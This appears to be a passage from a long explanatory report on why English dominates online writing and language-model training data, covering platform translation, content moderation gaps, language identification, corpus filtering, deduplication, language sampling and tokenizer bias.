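Programmers are a small minority of the people who write online. Billions of others write posts, comments and messages on mostly American social platforms, whose menus, help pages and rules were at first only in English. Nicholas and Bhatia describe these early versions as one way American companies entrenched English online.

An English-first platform could raise the share of English in online text in several ways. People who cannot read the menus may never join. Those who do may find that search, recommendations and translation work worse in their own language, so a post in English gets more readers. Where their language is hard to type, they may write in English, romanise their own language or record a voice message. Only writing in English adds English text, but software often misses romanised posts and voice messages.

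### Facebook's volunteer translators

Facebook opened to American university students in 2004 and worked only in English until February 2008, but it still spread abroad. When it released its first translation, into Spanish, the company reported that over 60 percent of its users lived outside the United States and that 2.8 million were in Spain and Latin America (Facebook, 2008). It had over a million active users in German-speaking countries by the time it released the German version a month later (Facebook, 2008).

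Users translated most of Facebook without pay. According to *Platform Internationalization* (Rush, 2008), bilingual users browsing the site saw a red link on each untranslated phrase and could translate it on the spot. Other users voted on the suggestions. Nearly 1,500 people translated the site into Spanish in under four weeks, settling on *dar un toque* for "poke". The most active translator wrote 1,284 of the winning sentences, almost 3 percent of the site. By September 2009, Facebook had more than 65 languages, according to *Introducing Translations for Facebook Connect* (Lee, 2009).

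Facebook's rivals MySpace and Friendster paid their translators, the Honolulu Advertiser reported. Critics accused Facebook of sloppiness and skimping, according to the Taipei Times (2008), while the company said it was improving its service in an innovative way. The Facebook engineer David Ellis (2009) writes in *A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website* that professional agencies checked most of the volunteers' work, which used up much of the saving. Facebook did save money on "unsupported" languages, beginning with Welsh, because professionals did not check those translations. Over 20,000 volunteers also worked on a joke version called "English (Pirate)". Volunteers probably still brought Facebook to more languages than paid translators would have, because a company has little reason to pay for translation into a language like Welsh.

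The expansion then stopped. Leung's *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance* reports that volunteers, always working from American English, added 108 languages in the first two years, but participation dwindled and Facebook retired the application in 2022. The World Economic Forum's *Which languages rule the internet?* (2015) gives about 120 languages for Facebook and 48 for Twitter. Leung recently counted 114 for Facebook and 48 for X (formerly Twitter). YouTube has 83, and Reddit has 11, all European. Some translations are incomplete. Anyone who sets Facebook to Hausa, for example, must choose a second language for the untranslated parts.

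In poorer countries, Facebook's language choices affected more than its own site. Its Free Basics programme lets mobile users visit a small selection of websites without data charges, and by 2019 it had reached 100 million people in 65 countries. Leung cites a review of the service in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines, which found that the menus in each country came in English and one other language, and that most of the websites were only in English.

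### What people write on English-first platforms

People often use a social platform's menus in one language and write posts in another. In a 2011 survey that Leung cites, nearly all Tunisian Facebook users had chosen the French menus, but more than half wrote to each other in Arabic. Egyptian users were evenly split between English and Arabic menus, but about three quarters wrote in Arabic.

Twitter's history also counts against a strong effect of the launch language. *How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (2016) examined 1.48 billion tweets from the platform's first three years, up to July 2009, and found that about 90% were in English and about 0.1% each were in Arabic and Chinese. Alshaabi, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *The growing amplification of social media*, ran a language detector on 118 billion tweets from 2009 to 2019. English was still the most common language,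 but Arabic had joined Japanese, Spanish and Portuguese in the top five. They attribute the very high English share in 2009 to Twitter's start in an English-speaking region.

English's share of Twitter trending topics also fell, from more than 87 percent in a 2011 analysis to less than 40 percent in 2018, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Twitter Trending Topics* (2019). However, software often misjudges the language of a single hashtag. On Facebook, the number of users grew faster in Portuguese (11.8 percent) and Arabic (9.2 percent) than in English (3.4 percent) in July 2010, according to Language on the Move's *Multilingualism 2.0* (2010).

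Reddit, however, stayed mostly English. Leung cites a study of nearly a million Reddit comments in which only 3 percent were in other languages. Twitter also began in English, so something else must explain the difference. One possibility is that Twitter users mostly see posts from people they choose to follow, so Japanese speakers can talk among themselves, whereas Reddit users post in large shared forums, where they have reason to use the language most members can read. Reddit has influenced language models more than its size suggests, because developers have used its links to judge which web pages are worth training on.

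Platforms can also favour English when they rank posts. In 2023 Twitter published part of the code that ranked tweets. According to Leung, the code promoted English tweets over those in all other languages, including Japanese and Spanish, and heavily demoted tweets in any language the reader did not appear to know. A bilingual user therefore had a reason to write in English even if most of their followers could read both languages. The published code does not show how large the effect was.

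Search has similar gaps. In a study of three million places on Google Maps, searches in English found half of them, while searches in Arabic, Chinese or Indonesian found about 10 percent and searches in Bengali found less than 1 percent.

The English that people write on Twitter is mostly American. Gonçalves, Loureiro-Porto and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the Americanization of English in Space and Time*, counted pairs such as "lorry" and "truck" in tweets from 2010 to 2016 whose location they knew. For each pair in each small area of the map they calculated

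V = (A − B) ÷ (A + B)

where A is the number of American forms and B the number of British ones. Thirty trucks and ten lorries give a V of 0.5, and V is −1 where everyone writes "lorry". American spelling and vocabulary led in every country they studied where people learn English as a foreign language, even though Western European schools have traditionally taught British English. American films and television are a likely reason. Of the countries where English is a first or second language, only Britain, Ireland and India kept mostly British vocabulary. India's schools therefore still leave a mark on its tweets, but elsewhere American influence is much easier to see than British.

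### English online in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia

Whose Knowledge?, a campaign for a more multilingual internet, surveyed 39 platforms, apps and devices with the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for Internet and Society in India. The campaign's *Does the internet speak your language?* (2022) reports that only about 500 languages have any information online and that over 90 percent of African users need a second language to navigate digital platforms. The second figure refers to menus, so many of these users may still write in their first language, as in Tunisia.

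*Language and Coloniality* (Meital and Jason, 2022), written for the Ugandan organisation Pollicy, reviews earlier research on three East African countries where this has turned out differently. In Uganda, which Britain ruled, people from regions with different languages use English to communicate, especially online. They also treat it as a "verifying" language that makes a statement seem more legitimate or intelligent, while they associate Luganda, the most widely spoken local language, with music, trade and religion. So an educated Ugandan has a reason to write a post in English if they want strangers to take it seriously, whatever language the platform's menus are in.

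Tanzania, also a former British territory, adopted Swahili, the language its independence movement had campaigned in. Microsoft software and Linux had Swahili versions in the early 2000s. Swahili has succeeded partly by displacing Tanzania's smaller languages, which some young people now consider inferior.

No European power formally colonised Ethiopia, yet English makes up 80 to 90 percent of the country's web content and Amharic most of the rest. English spread through the schools, where Emperor Haile Selassie's government introduced it as the language of science and technology, under strong British and American influence. Students needed it to enter the country's only university. Teaching after primary school is still in English, although only an elite speaks it well. English can therefore dominate a country's web without colonial rule. English-language higher education may be enough,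 and Ethiopia's government chose it because Britain and America were already powerful.

Script also mattered in Ethiopia. In one study of Facebook, more than half of the Amharic comments were in Latin letters, although Facebook supported the Ethiopic script. Apple did not add an Amharic keyboard to the iPhone until 2021. When Ethiopia's regions gained self-government in 1991, leaders of the Oromo, the largest ethnic group, switched their language from Ethiopic to Latin script, partly because computers supported Latin better.

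According to the Internet Society's *What if the Internet doesn't speak your language?*, Pollicy's research found that English dominates online regardless of a country's official language. The figures for Ethiopia support this, but Meital and Jason give no comparable figures for Tanzania.

### Spending on moderation

Facebook's support for a language can stop at the menus. Leung's figures, which come from different years, show how coverage shrinks as the work gets more expensive:

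| On Facebook | Languages |
|---|---|
| Posts, by the company's own estimate | over 160 |
| Menus | 114 |
| Published rules | 97 |
| Automatic translation of posts | 92 |
| Human moderators | about 50 |
| Automatic detection of hate speech | about 30 |

Nicholas and Bhatia report that Meta, Facebook's parent company, has also claimed one of its language models can detect harmful content in all 100 languages it was trained on. But such a model will classify posts in any of these languages, whether or not it does so reliably, and Meta publishes no error rates by language. Its Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against moderation decisions, asked for these rates in 2021. In February 2026 Meta still described the work as in progress.

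The clearest evidence of unequal spending comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that a former employee disclosed in 2021. They show that 87 percent of the budget for classifying misinformation went to the United States, which had about 10 percent of daily users. That is about 60 times as much per user as in the rest of the world. Facebook replied that the figure left out its fact-checking partners, most of which worked outside the United States. Counting them would reduce the gap, but Facebook did not say by how much.

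A shortage of data cannot explain all of the difference in moderation between languages. Italian and Spanish both have plenty of text for training software. Yet in a study of coronavirus misinformation that fact-checkers had already identified, Facebook had put no warning on 68 percent of the posts in Italian and 70 percent of those in Spanish, compared with 29 percent of those in English.

Facebook's neglect of Burmese had terrible consequences in Myanmar. In 2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator, based in Dublin, and colleagues could not reach that person for hours while a viral post was setting off violence. In 2015 it had at most four for 7.3 million users. Around 2017, mass violence against Rohingya Muslims killed about 10,000 people and displaced more than 700,000. United Nations investigators found that Facebook had been slow and ineffective in curbing the hate speech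 that fuelled the violence. Facebook's translation software rendered a post calling for the killing of every Muslim in the country as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The company conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough and hired dozens of Burmese-speaking moderators, but it would have needed about 800 to have as many per user as it had in Germany.

Meta put Ethiopia in its highest risk category in late 2020 and built software to detect violations of its rules in Amharic and Oromo. But Amnesty International found the company too slow to act on harmful posts during the war in Tigray, which killed up to 600,000 civilians between 2020 and 2022. Plaintiffs suing Meta for $1.6 billion accuse it of fuelling the war and say it could review posts in only four of Ethiopia's 85 languages. Meta replied that it employed people with local expertise and was improving detection in Amharic, Oromo,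 Somali and Tigrinya. Most Ethiopians speak one of those four, so the speed and quality of the reviews probably mattered more than the number of languages.

These cases show which users the company spent money to protect, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people switched to English. In Myanmar, people wrote enormous amounts of Burmese on the platform even though the company could barely read it. Abuse and wrongful removals may well drive some people away from posting in their own language, but none of these studies measures how many.

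### Text and speech that crawlers miss

Much of what people write on platforms never reaches a training set built from web pages. A crawler cannot read private chats or most posts behind a login, and it cannot collect voice notes. It may get only the title and description from a video page. According to Leung, everyday local languages often flourish in these places. Zimbabweans, for example, tend to search for information in English and socialise online in African languages. A web crawl therefore records much of their English writing but little of their writing in Shona or Ndebele.

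A language can be much more common in online video than in website text. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) cites an estimate from random samples that 20.1 percent of YouTube's videos at the end of 2022 were in English, 7.6 percent in Hindi and 6.2 percent in Spanish, although Hindi has a far smaller presence than Spanish on websites. In the paper's own sample, more than half of the Hindi videos dated from 2023 and only 7 percent from before 2020. McGrady and colleagues think the main reason for this growth is India's ban on TikTok in June 2020, after which YouTube launched its short-video service there first.

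Hindi videos are also much shorter, averaging 196 seconds against 635 for English. YouTube has less than three times as many English videos as Hindi ones, but it would have roughly eight times as many minutes of English. Both counts are rough, because software is less reliable when videos contain music, background noise or speakers who mix languages, and because the boundary between Hindi and Urdu is unclear. The text attached to a video can also be misleading. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) notes that most TikTok videos come from Asian countries, where people also use English hashtags.

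Software can now turn some speech into text. McGrady and colleagues identified languages with Whisper, a speech-recognition program that OpenAI created to transcribe YouTube videos for training its models, according to a New York Times report they cite. Transcription could help Hindi a great deal, but it helps less with languages that speech recognition handles badly. More than a third of the world's languages have no written form to transcribe them into.

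Platforms have also given speakers of many languages a place to write informally in public, which newspapers and broadcasters rarely offered. The Indigenous Tweets project searched Twitter for small languages and found people writing in 185 of them, most of which had neither menus nor automatic translation on the site. Alshaabi and colleagues' detector could recognise only 173 languages, large and small, so it could not identify much of this writing. A few hundred active writers produce far too few tweets to train a model, but their tweets show that people will write in a small language when they have readers.

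## How web pages become training data, and where other languages are lost

English makes up about 42 percent of the pages in Common Crawl's archive, but it made up 93 percent of the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Developers' choices about which published pages to use therefore account for much of English's lead in training data. Developers collect pages, sort them by language, discard those they consider poor, remove copies and choose how much text in each language to train on. Almost every step affects an Amharic news page differently from an English one.

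### Choosing which pages to collect

At least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 learned from filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive, according to a Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites. Its crawler gives priority to sites that are close to the rest of the web. It measures closeness by harmonic centrality:

H(x) = Σ 1 ÷ d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x, and the sum runs over all other sites. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. Common Crawl also uses PageRank, Google's original measure, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a site that many others link to.

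Neither measure takes language into account, but sites link mostly to others in their own language or in English. An Amharic newspaper in Addis Ababa therefore gets most of its links from other Amharic sites, which get few links from sites in other languages. An English-language newspaper in the same city can get links from anywhere. The Amharic paper usually ranks lower, though the gap is smaller under harmonic centrality than under a simple count of links, because one link from a well-connected site shortens the path to it from almost every other site. In 2018 and 2019 the crawler found many of its new pages by starting from the home pages of the highest-ranked sites and following links for a few steps.

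Common Crawl says its data "has always been biased towards English content". In July 2019 it added 2 million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages, but the same crawl took 900 million addresses from the sitemaps that websites publish for search engines. Since December 2024 it has asked speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

When developers respect website owners' objections, they lose a larger share of their English text than of their text in other languages. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model built at Swiss universities. Its developers removed all text from sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, including pages that crawlers had collected years earlier. They lost about 8 percent of their English text and 4 percent of their text in other languages.

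### Identifying the language

A language detector compares the short sequences of letters in a text with those typical of each language it covers. "The" and "ing", for example, point to English. Common Crawl's detector, CLD2, can only assign a page to one of the roughly 160 languages it covers, or to none.

Amharic is usually written in the Ethiopic script, so it is easy to tell from English but harder to tell from Tigrinya, which uses the same script. The problem is worse for the many Ethiopians who type Amharic in Latin letters, because a detector trained on Amharic in Ethiopic script will probably label their writing as another language.

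Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, tested eight detectors on real web text. Volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, marked the language of passages from Common Crawl and a related collection, which gave 373,230 lines in 109 languages. The score for each language, called F1, combines precision (P), the share of the lines labelled Amharic that really are Amharic, with recall (R), the share of the Amharic lines that the detector found:

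F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the detectors. The first two score columns leave out languages a detector does not cover, and the last column counts them as zero.

| Detector | Languages covered | Clean, translated text | Web text | Web text, all 109 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 158 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| fastText (Meta's version) | 218 | 92.2 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
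| GlotLID | 1,868 | 96.5 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 193 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 99 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 34.3 |

Every detector did worse on web text than on the clean text that developers usually test with. CLD2 had the best score for the languages it covers, but it does not cover 41 of the 109. GlotLID leaves out only 13, and across all the test sets combined, it was more accurate than CLD2 on the 76 languages that most of the detectors cover. But it is about fourteen times slower, which matters when sorting billions of pages.

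The real situation is probably worse than these scores suggest, because the researchers had to use existing detectors to find passages for the volunteers, so the benchmark contains little of the text that all detectors miss. Some volunteers could hardly take part because the detectors had found so few documents in their languages. General-purpose language models don't yet solve the problem either. On a sample from all the test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 91.8 on the 76 shared languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5, but only 66.6 on African languages, compared with GlotLID's 90.6. Newer models may do better, but running one over a whole crawl would cost far more than running a small detector.

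Detection errors do the most damage to collections of rare languages, because even a tiny share of the web's English pages can outnumber all the real pages in a rare language. GlotLID mislabelled an English list of football tags as Banjar, a language of Borneo. An announcement of Common Crawl's benchmark *CommonLID* (2026) shows an English footnote about the names of Nigerian states that a detector had labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. Suppose a crawl contains 10 million English pages and 1,000 Dagbani ones, and a detector finds 90 percent of the Dagbani pages but mislabels one English page in 10,000 as Dagbani. The "Dagbani" collection then has 900 real pages and 1,000 English ones, so more than half of it is wrong. The English collection has lost only 0.01 percent of its pages.

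### What auditors found in multilingual collections

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check the contents of five widely used collections of this kind. The volunteers read up to 100 lines from each of 205 language-specific corpora (bodies of text) in these collections. Two of the collections, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary text. The other three pair sentences with translations, and a pair counted as correct only if the translation was also right.

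| Collection | Correct, average over languages (%) | Correct, weighted by size (%) | Corpora less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 87 | 99 | 11 of 51 |
| mC4 | 72 | 93 | 9 of 48 |
| ParaCrawl | 76 | 83 | 4 of 21 |
| CCAligned | 29 | 54 | 44 of 65 |
| WikiMatrix | 24 | 51 | 19 of 20 |

Fifteen of the 205 corpora contained no correct sentences. Much of the "Shona" in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, from Ghana, because the detector did not cover Kinyarwanda or Twi and labelled the text as a language that looked similar. The worst corpora included those for African languages, such as Oromo, Somali and Luganda, and those in Latin letters for languages that normally use another script. In CCAligned, all the sampled Urdu in its own script was correct, but only 0.5 percent of the romanised Urdu was.

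The second column of figures helps explain why few people had noticed. A developer who draws lines at random from all of mC4 will mostly see English, Russian, Spanish and other large languages, whose text is nearly perfect. Developers had also tested the collections mainly on European languages.

The auditors deliberately looked at the smallest corpora, so their averages overstate the problem for a typical language. Many of the volunteers did not speak the languages they checked. They agreed with proficient speakers 79 percent of the time on whether a sentence was correct, in a subset of CCAligned. The broad finding still holds, because people can recognise a corpus that consists of menus and English without knowing the language it is supposed to contain.

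When Kreutzer and colleagues filtered CCAligned with a more accurate detector, the share of correct sentences rose from 8 to 80 percent for Lingala and from 2 to 33 percent for Oromo. But the detector also removed half of the correct sentences in each language, probably leaving too few for training.

Poor text also seems to lead to poor models. Across 21 languages, the quality of one model's translations into English had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences and 0.66 with the amount of data. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the number of correct sentences, which had a correlation of 0.73 with translation quality.

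### What newer collections changed

FineWeb2, which the AI company Hugging Face released with Swiss researchers, is one of the largest attempts to keep more of the web's non-English text. To build it, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) took 96 Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024, set aside the English, and used the language identifier GlotLID to sort the rest into 1,868 combinations of language and script.

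GlotLID gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1, and earlier collections had used one cut-off for every language. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on text with different cut-offs and found that Arabic and Russian did best above 0.8, but Swahili did best at about 0.3. They therefore set the cut-off for each language from its own scores:

cut-off = median − standard deviation, but at least 0.3 and at most 0.9

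For smaller languages, they also made lists of words that are common in each language and rare in others. In about a third of the languages, more than 10 percent of documents contained none of these words. They removed most of those documents, which for some languages raised the share of correctly labeled documents by almost 30 percentage points.

HPLT 3.0, from a European group of universities, contains about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), Oepen, Arefev and colleagues had speakers check samples in 23 languages. In most of these languages, no more than 4 percent of the documents were in the wrong language. The exceptions were mainly languages closely related to a larger one. Between 66 and 75 percent of the "Bosnian" documents were in another language, mostly Serbian, as were between 19 and 31 percent of the "Asturian" documents, often Spanish. For Yoruba,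 the only African language checked, the share was between 4 and 11 percent. That is much better than what the auditors found in 2021, but a sample with one African language cannot show whether Oromo has improved as much.

Correct identification does not make the text varied. For many small languages, the Bible is the only clean text available to teach a detector, so the detector learns to recognise biblical language and finds more of it. In 70 percent of FineWeb2's combinations of language and script, over half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model that learns from them will meet few conversations, recipes or football reports in those languages. (Missionaries translated the Bible into many of these languages, some of them during colonial rule, so European expansion is also part of the reason that they have any text online.)

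### How filters decide what is good writing

Web pages include menus, spam and lists of search terms, which developers try to remove before training. The simplest filters use fixed rules. One common rule, which *AboutMe* (2024) reproduces, keeps a page only if its words average between 3 and 10 characters. That suits English, but Chinese words usually have one or two characters. Another rule, used for mC4, keeps a page only if it has at least three lines of 200 or more characters. Amharic is written in Ethiopic script, in which a letter normally stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so 200 characters of Amharic contain much more text than 200 characters of English. An Amharic page could therefore fail the rule when its English translation would pass.

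For GPT-3, OpenAI used a filter that learned from examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that the good examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit posts that had at least three points from other users. The bad examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. From the words on each page, the program learned to give it a score, s, between 0 and 1 for how much it resembled the good examples. OpenAI then kept each page with a probability of

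(2 − s)⁻⁹

so a page with a score of 1 was certain to stay, a page with 0.9 had a 42 percent chance and a page with 0.5 had less than 3 percent. Altogether OpenAI discarded about 98.7 percent of the data, according to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021).

Reddit is almost entirely in English, while most of Common Crawl is in other languages. If the other good examples were also mainly in English, the program could have distinguished good examples from bad ones partly by language, and any Amharic word would have counted against a page. This may be one reason GPT-3's data had more than twice Common Crawl's share of English, although OpenAI has not published a breakdown by language at each step.

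The filter also scored some kinds of English higher than others. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas, got higher scores. The effects were modest. Doubling local home values raised the average score by one percentage point, with other factors held constant, and all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

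The subject of an article mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points. The scores had little to do with other measures of writing quality. Unreliable news sites scored as well as reliable ones, and Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction.

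All of these students were American and wrote in English, so the study cannot show how the filter would treat an Indian or Nigerian newspaper. But the ten most common sites in the open copy of WebText that the researchers used were all British, American or Canadian, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. A filter that scores pages by their resemblance to those sites may well give lower scores to English written in Lagos. If so, writing from a former colony that adopted English would still be less likely to get into the training data.

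Many current filters instead learn from examples that a language model has rated for quality. For *Gaperon* (2025), an English and French model, a language model rated 500,000 documents on grammar, suitability for readers and other qualities. The developers then trained a much smaller program to imitate these ratings, because running the large model on every page would have taken too much computing power. Other filters select educational content. These methods replace the preferences of Reddit users with ratings from a model trained mostly on English, and they still favour formal writing on approved subjects.

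Small languages often get no quality filter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used filtered text for English and the 20 largest other languages. For each of those 20, including German, they kept the best third of the pages in the early stages of training and the best tenth later. For the remaining languages, including Amharic, they had too little text to select from. They kept a random third of those pages, and later a random tenth, so that these languages would not gain a larger share of the training data. They filtered hateful and abusive text in only nine languages, which did not include Amharic, so the model learned from any abuse in the Amharic pages they kept.

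Penedo and colleagues used simple rules but adapted them to each language. They based the limits for word length and similar features on the language's Wikipedia, or on the texts used to train GlotLID if the language had no Wikipedia. They also required every document to contain at least two of the language's most common words. This was a problem where Wikipedias contained so much English that many of the "common words" were English. For 11 of the 14 languages tested, models trained on the resulting collection did better than models trained on earlier multilingual collections. Hindi, Swahili and Telugu were among the test languages, but Amharic was not. For some languages, collections filtered with rules that experts had designed for that language alone were still better.

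### Removing copies

The same news story may appear on fifty websites, and a crawler may collect each of them every month. Developers remove most such copies because they waste training time and can make models worse. A program called MinHash finds near-copies without comparing every pair of pages in full. It breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words and condenses them into a set of numbers that similar pages tend to share. Penedo and colleagues used 14 groups of 8 numbers and treated two pages as copies if all the numbers in any group matched. If two pages have a share s of their sequences in common, the chance of a match is

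1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is about 5 percent when they share half of their sequences and 92 percent when they share four fifths.

Developers often apply this step more strictly to other languages than to English. Penedo and colleagues compared each language's pages across all 96 archives to find copies. The English counterpart, FineWeb, removed copies only within each archive, so an English page that stayed online for years could appear dozens of times. Oepen and colleagues removed copies across their whole collection for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, which would have required too much computation.

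The result is a large shift towards English. About 40 percent of the documents Penedo and colleagues started with were English. By Oepen and colleagues' count, the finished English collection, FineWeb, has 24 billion documents, and FineWeb2, which covers other languages, has 5 billion, so English makes up 83 percent of the total. Other filters and later additions explain some of the increase, but repeated English pages probably explain a large part of it. Anyone who uses the size of these collections to measure how much people have written in English is counting many pages several times.

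Strictly removing copies has advantages for small languages. In the previous version of HPLT, which kept copies from separate crawls, more than 20 languages had at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia. In the new version, only seven do. Some copying is a sign of quality, however. Penedo and colleagues found that their filters rejected pages most often when they had either no copies or very many. They therefore repeated pages from the best groups in between, up to ten times each, and the resulting models improved.

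### Mixing the languages

The developer finally decides how much of each language to show the model. If English has 90 percent of the text and the model sees languages in proportion, it will spend 90 percent of its training on English. Many developers reduce the imbalance with a formula that Meta's researchers used for the multilingual models XLM and XLM-R, and that *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still follows:

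qᵢ = pᵢ^α ÷ Σ pⱼ^α

Here pᵢ is a language's share of the available text, qᵢ is its share of training, and α is a number between 0 and 1. When α = 1, each language's share of training equals its share of the available text, and when α = 0, every language gets the same share of training.

Suppose three languages make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of the text, and α is 0.3. Raising each share to that power gives 0.969, 0.486 and 0.251, which add up to 1.706. Dividing each result by this total gives new shares of 57, 28 and 15 percent. The last column of the table shows how many times training uses each text in the smallest language if the training run processes as much text as the collection contains.

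| α | Largest language (%) | Middle language (%) | Smallest language (%) | Passes through the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 16 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 57 | 28 | 15 | 15 |
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

At α = 0.3, the smallest language appears about 15 times as often as its share warrants. With a collection of a trillion tokens, the model would train on 147 billion tokens of that language, but the collection would contain only 10 billion, so the same text would be repeated. Repetition brings diminishing returns, as the *ATLAS* study found, and makes a model more likely to memorise passages and reproduce them word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tried to prevent this memorisation by excluding about 2 percent of the tokens from the training error, so that the model could not learn whole passages exactly.

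Repeating a small corpus also repeats its mistakes. If half of it is really English menus and text in a neighbouring language, the model trains on that material 15 times too. The repetition also leaves less training for larger languages. In the example, the largest language drops from 900 billion tokens to 568 billion, so its speakers may get a slightly worse model.

The formula works poorly for very small languages. If a fourth language had 0.01 percent of the text, α = 0.3 would give it 3.6 percent of the training, and the model would train on its text more than 350 times. A developer who wants to avoid that must raise α, limit the repetition or leave the language out.

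Some developers also decide when in training a language appears. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes models trained on 5.1 trillion tokens. The developers added Bengali, Urdu, Nepali and six other languages only after 4.1 trillion tokens, when they reduced the weight of English to make room. Bengali has far more speakers than most of the languages with large text collections, but it was absent from the first 80 percent of the training.

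### How much English models learn from

Few developers publish the exact share of each language in their training data. The table lists figures for some models whose developers have disclosed at least part of the mixture. Code and mathematics make up much of the remainder.

| Model | Year | English (%) | Other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 93 | 7 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 89.7 | about 2 |
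| Llama 3 | 2024 | not given, at most 75 | 8 |
| Apertus | 2025 | about 55 | about 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | not given | 5 |
| MrBERT | 2026 | 67 | 29 |

The figures for Llama 2 come from *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), and another 8.4 percent of its data was unidentified, mainly code. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3's data was 50 percent general knowledge and 25 percent mathematics and reasoning. Even if all of that were English, the English share would be about 15 percentage points lower than in Llama 2. Code and mathematics made up more of the difference than other languages did. Meta supports Llama 3 in eight languages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and only Hindi and Thai come from outside Europe.

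The share of English has not fallen steadily in newer models. Apertus has a large share of other languages because its developers intended it to, and it covers 1,811 of them. English makes up 67 percent of MrBERT's training data, calculated from the token counts in *MrBERT* (2026). Its other languages are all European, and the largest is Spanish, with 9 percent. Even a model built for another language can learn mostly from English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that German made up 7.2 percent of the main phase of training, which the model's developers describe as deliberately more than usual. They compare it with the 5 percent for all languages other than English in Nemotron 3 Nano, a model from the chip company Nvidia whose recipe they adapted.

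These choices weaken the claim that training data is mostly English simply because the web is. A developer who starts from Common Crawl has more text in other languages than in English, and could train a model on roughly equal amounts of English and non-English text, as the Apertus team nearly did. Developers have practical reasons for using more English, since their best filters, tests and collections of mathematics are in English. Earlier researchers, many of them at American companies, built these tools for English first. Developers have much less choice with Amharic, because people have written far fewer pages in it. They can repeat those pages during training, but changing the mix of languages doesn't give them any new Amharic text.

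The companies behind the leading closed models do not disclose how much of their training data is English. Even some developers who let anyone download their models keep the proportions secret, as Google did with Gemma 2 and Alibaba with Qwen2.5. Outsiders can get some clues from a model's tokenizer, because it builds its vocabulary by joining the most frequent sequences first. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used the order of these joins to estimate that 48.5 percent of the text Meta used to extend Llama 3's tokenizer was in languages other than English. That is six times those languages' share of the model's training data. A tokenizer can therefore suggest which languages a company planned to support, but it is a poor guide to how much text in each language the model was trained on.

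## What the imbalance does to language models

AI companies charge developers by the token, and every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can take in at once. If a tokenizer's vocabulary makes it split Amharic into more tokens than the equivalent English, the same request costs more in Amharic, the answer takes longer to arrive, and less of a long document fits in the context window.

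### How tokenizers come to favour English

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with a method called byte-pair encoding. The program starts with the 256 possible bytes as its only tokens and reads a sample of text. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, joins them into a new token and replaces the pair with it everywhere in the sample. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance, about 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o.

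Suppose the sample contains the English word "water" 900 times and the Amharic word for it, ውሃ, 10 times. The English word takes five bytes and the Amharic one takes six. If the vocabulary has room for four new tokens, English gets them all:

| Step | Pair joined | "water" | ውሃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | w, a, t, e, r (5 tokens) | 6 tokens |
| 1 | w + a | wa, t, e, r (4) | 6 |
| 2 | wa + t | wat, e, r (3) | 6 |
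| 3 | wat + e | wate, r (2) | 6 |
| 4 | wate + r | water (1) | 6 |

With a larger vocabulary, the program would also join the Amharic bytes, but only after it had joined the bytes of every English string that occurs more than ten times.

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) built tokenizers with 50,000-token vocabularies from samples of European Parliament proceedings, varying only the share of French. With no French in the sample, French text needed 1.8 times as many tokens as the same text in English. With a quarter of the sample in French, it needed 1.17 times as many. Going from a quarter to three quarters reduced the French token count by only another 2.3 percent and increased the English count by 3.8 percent. A modest share therefore removes most of a language's disadvantage, although a tokenizer for a hundred languages has to divide its vocabulary among all of them.

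### What a sentence costs

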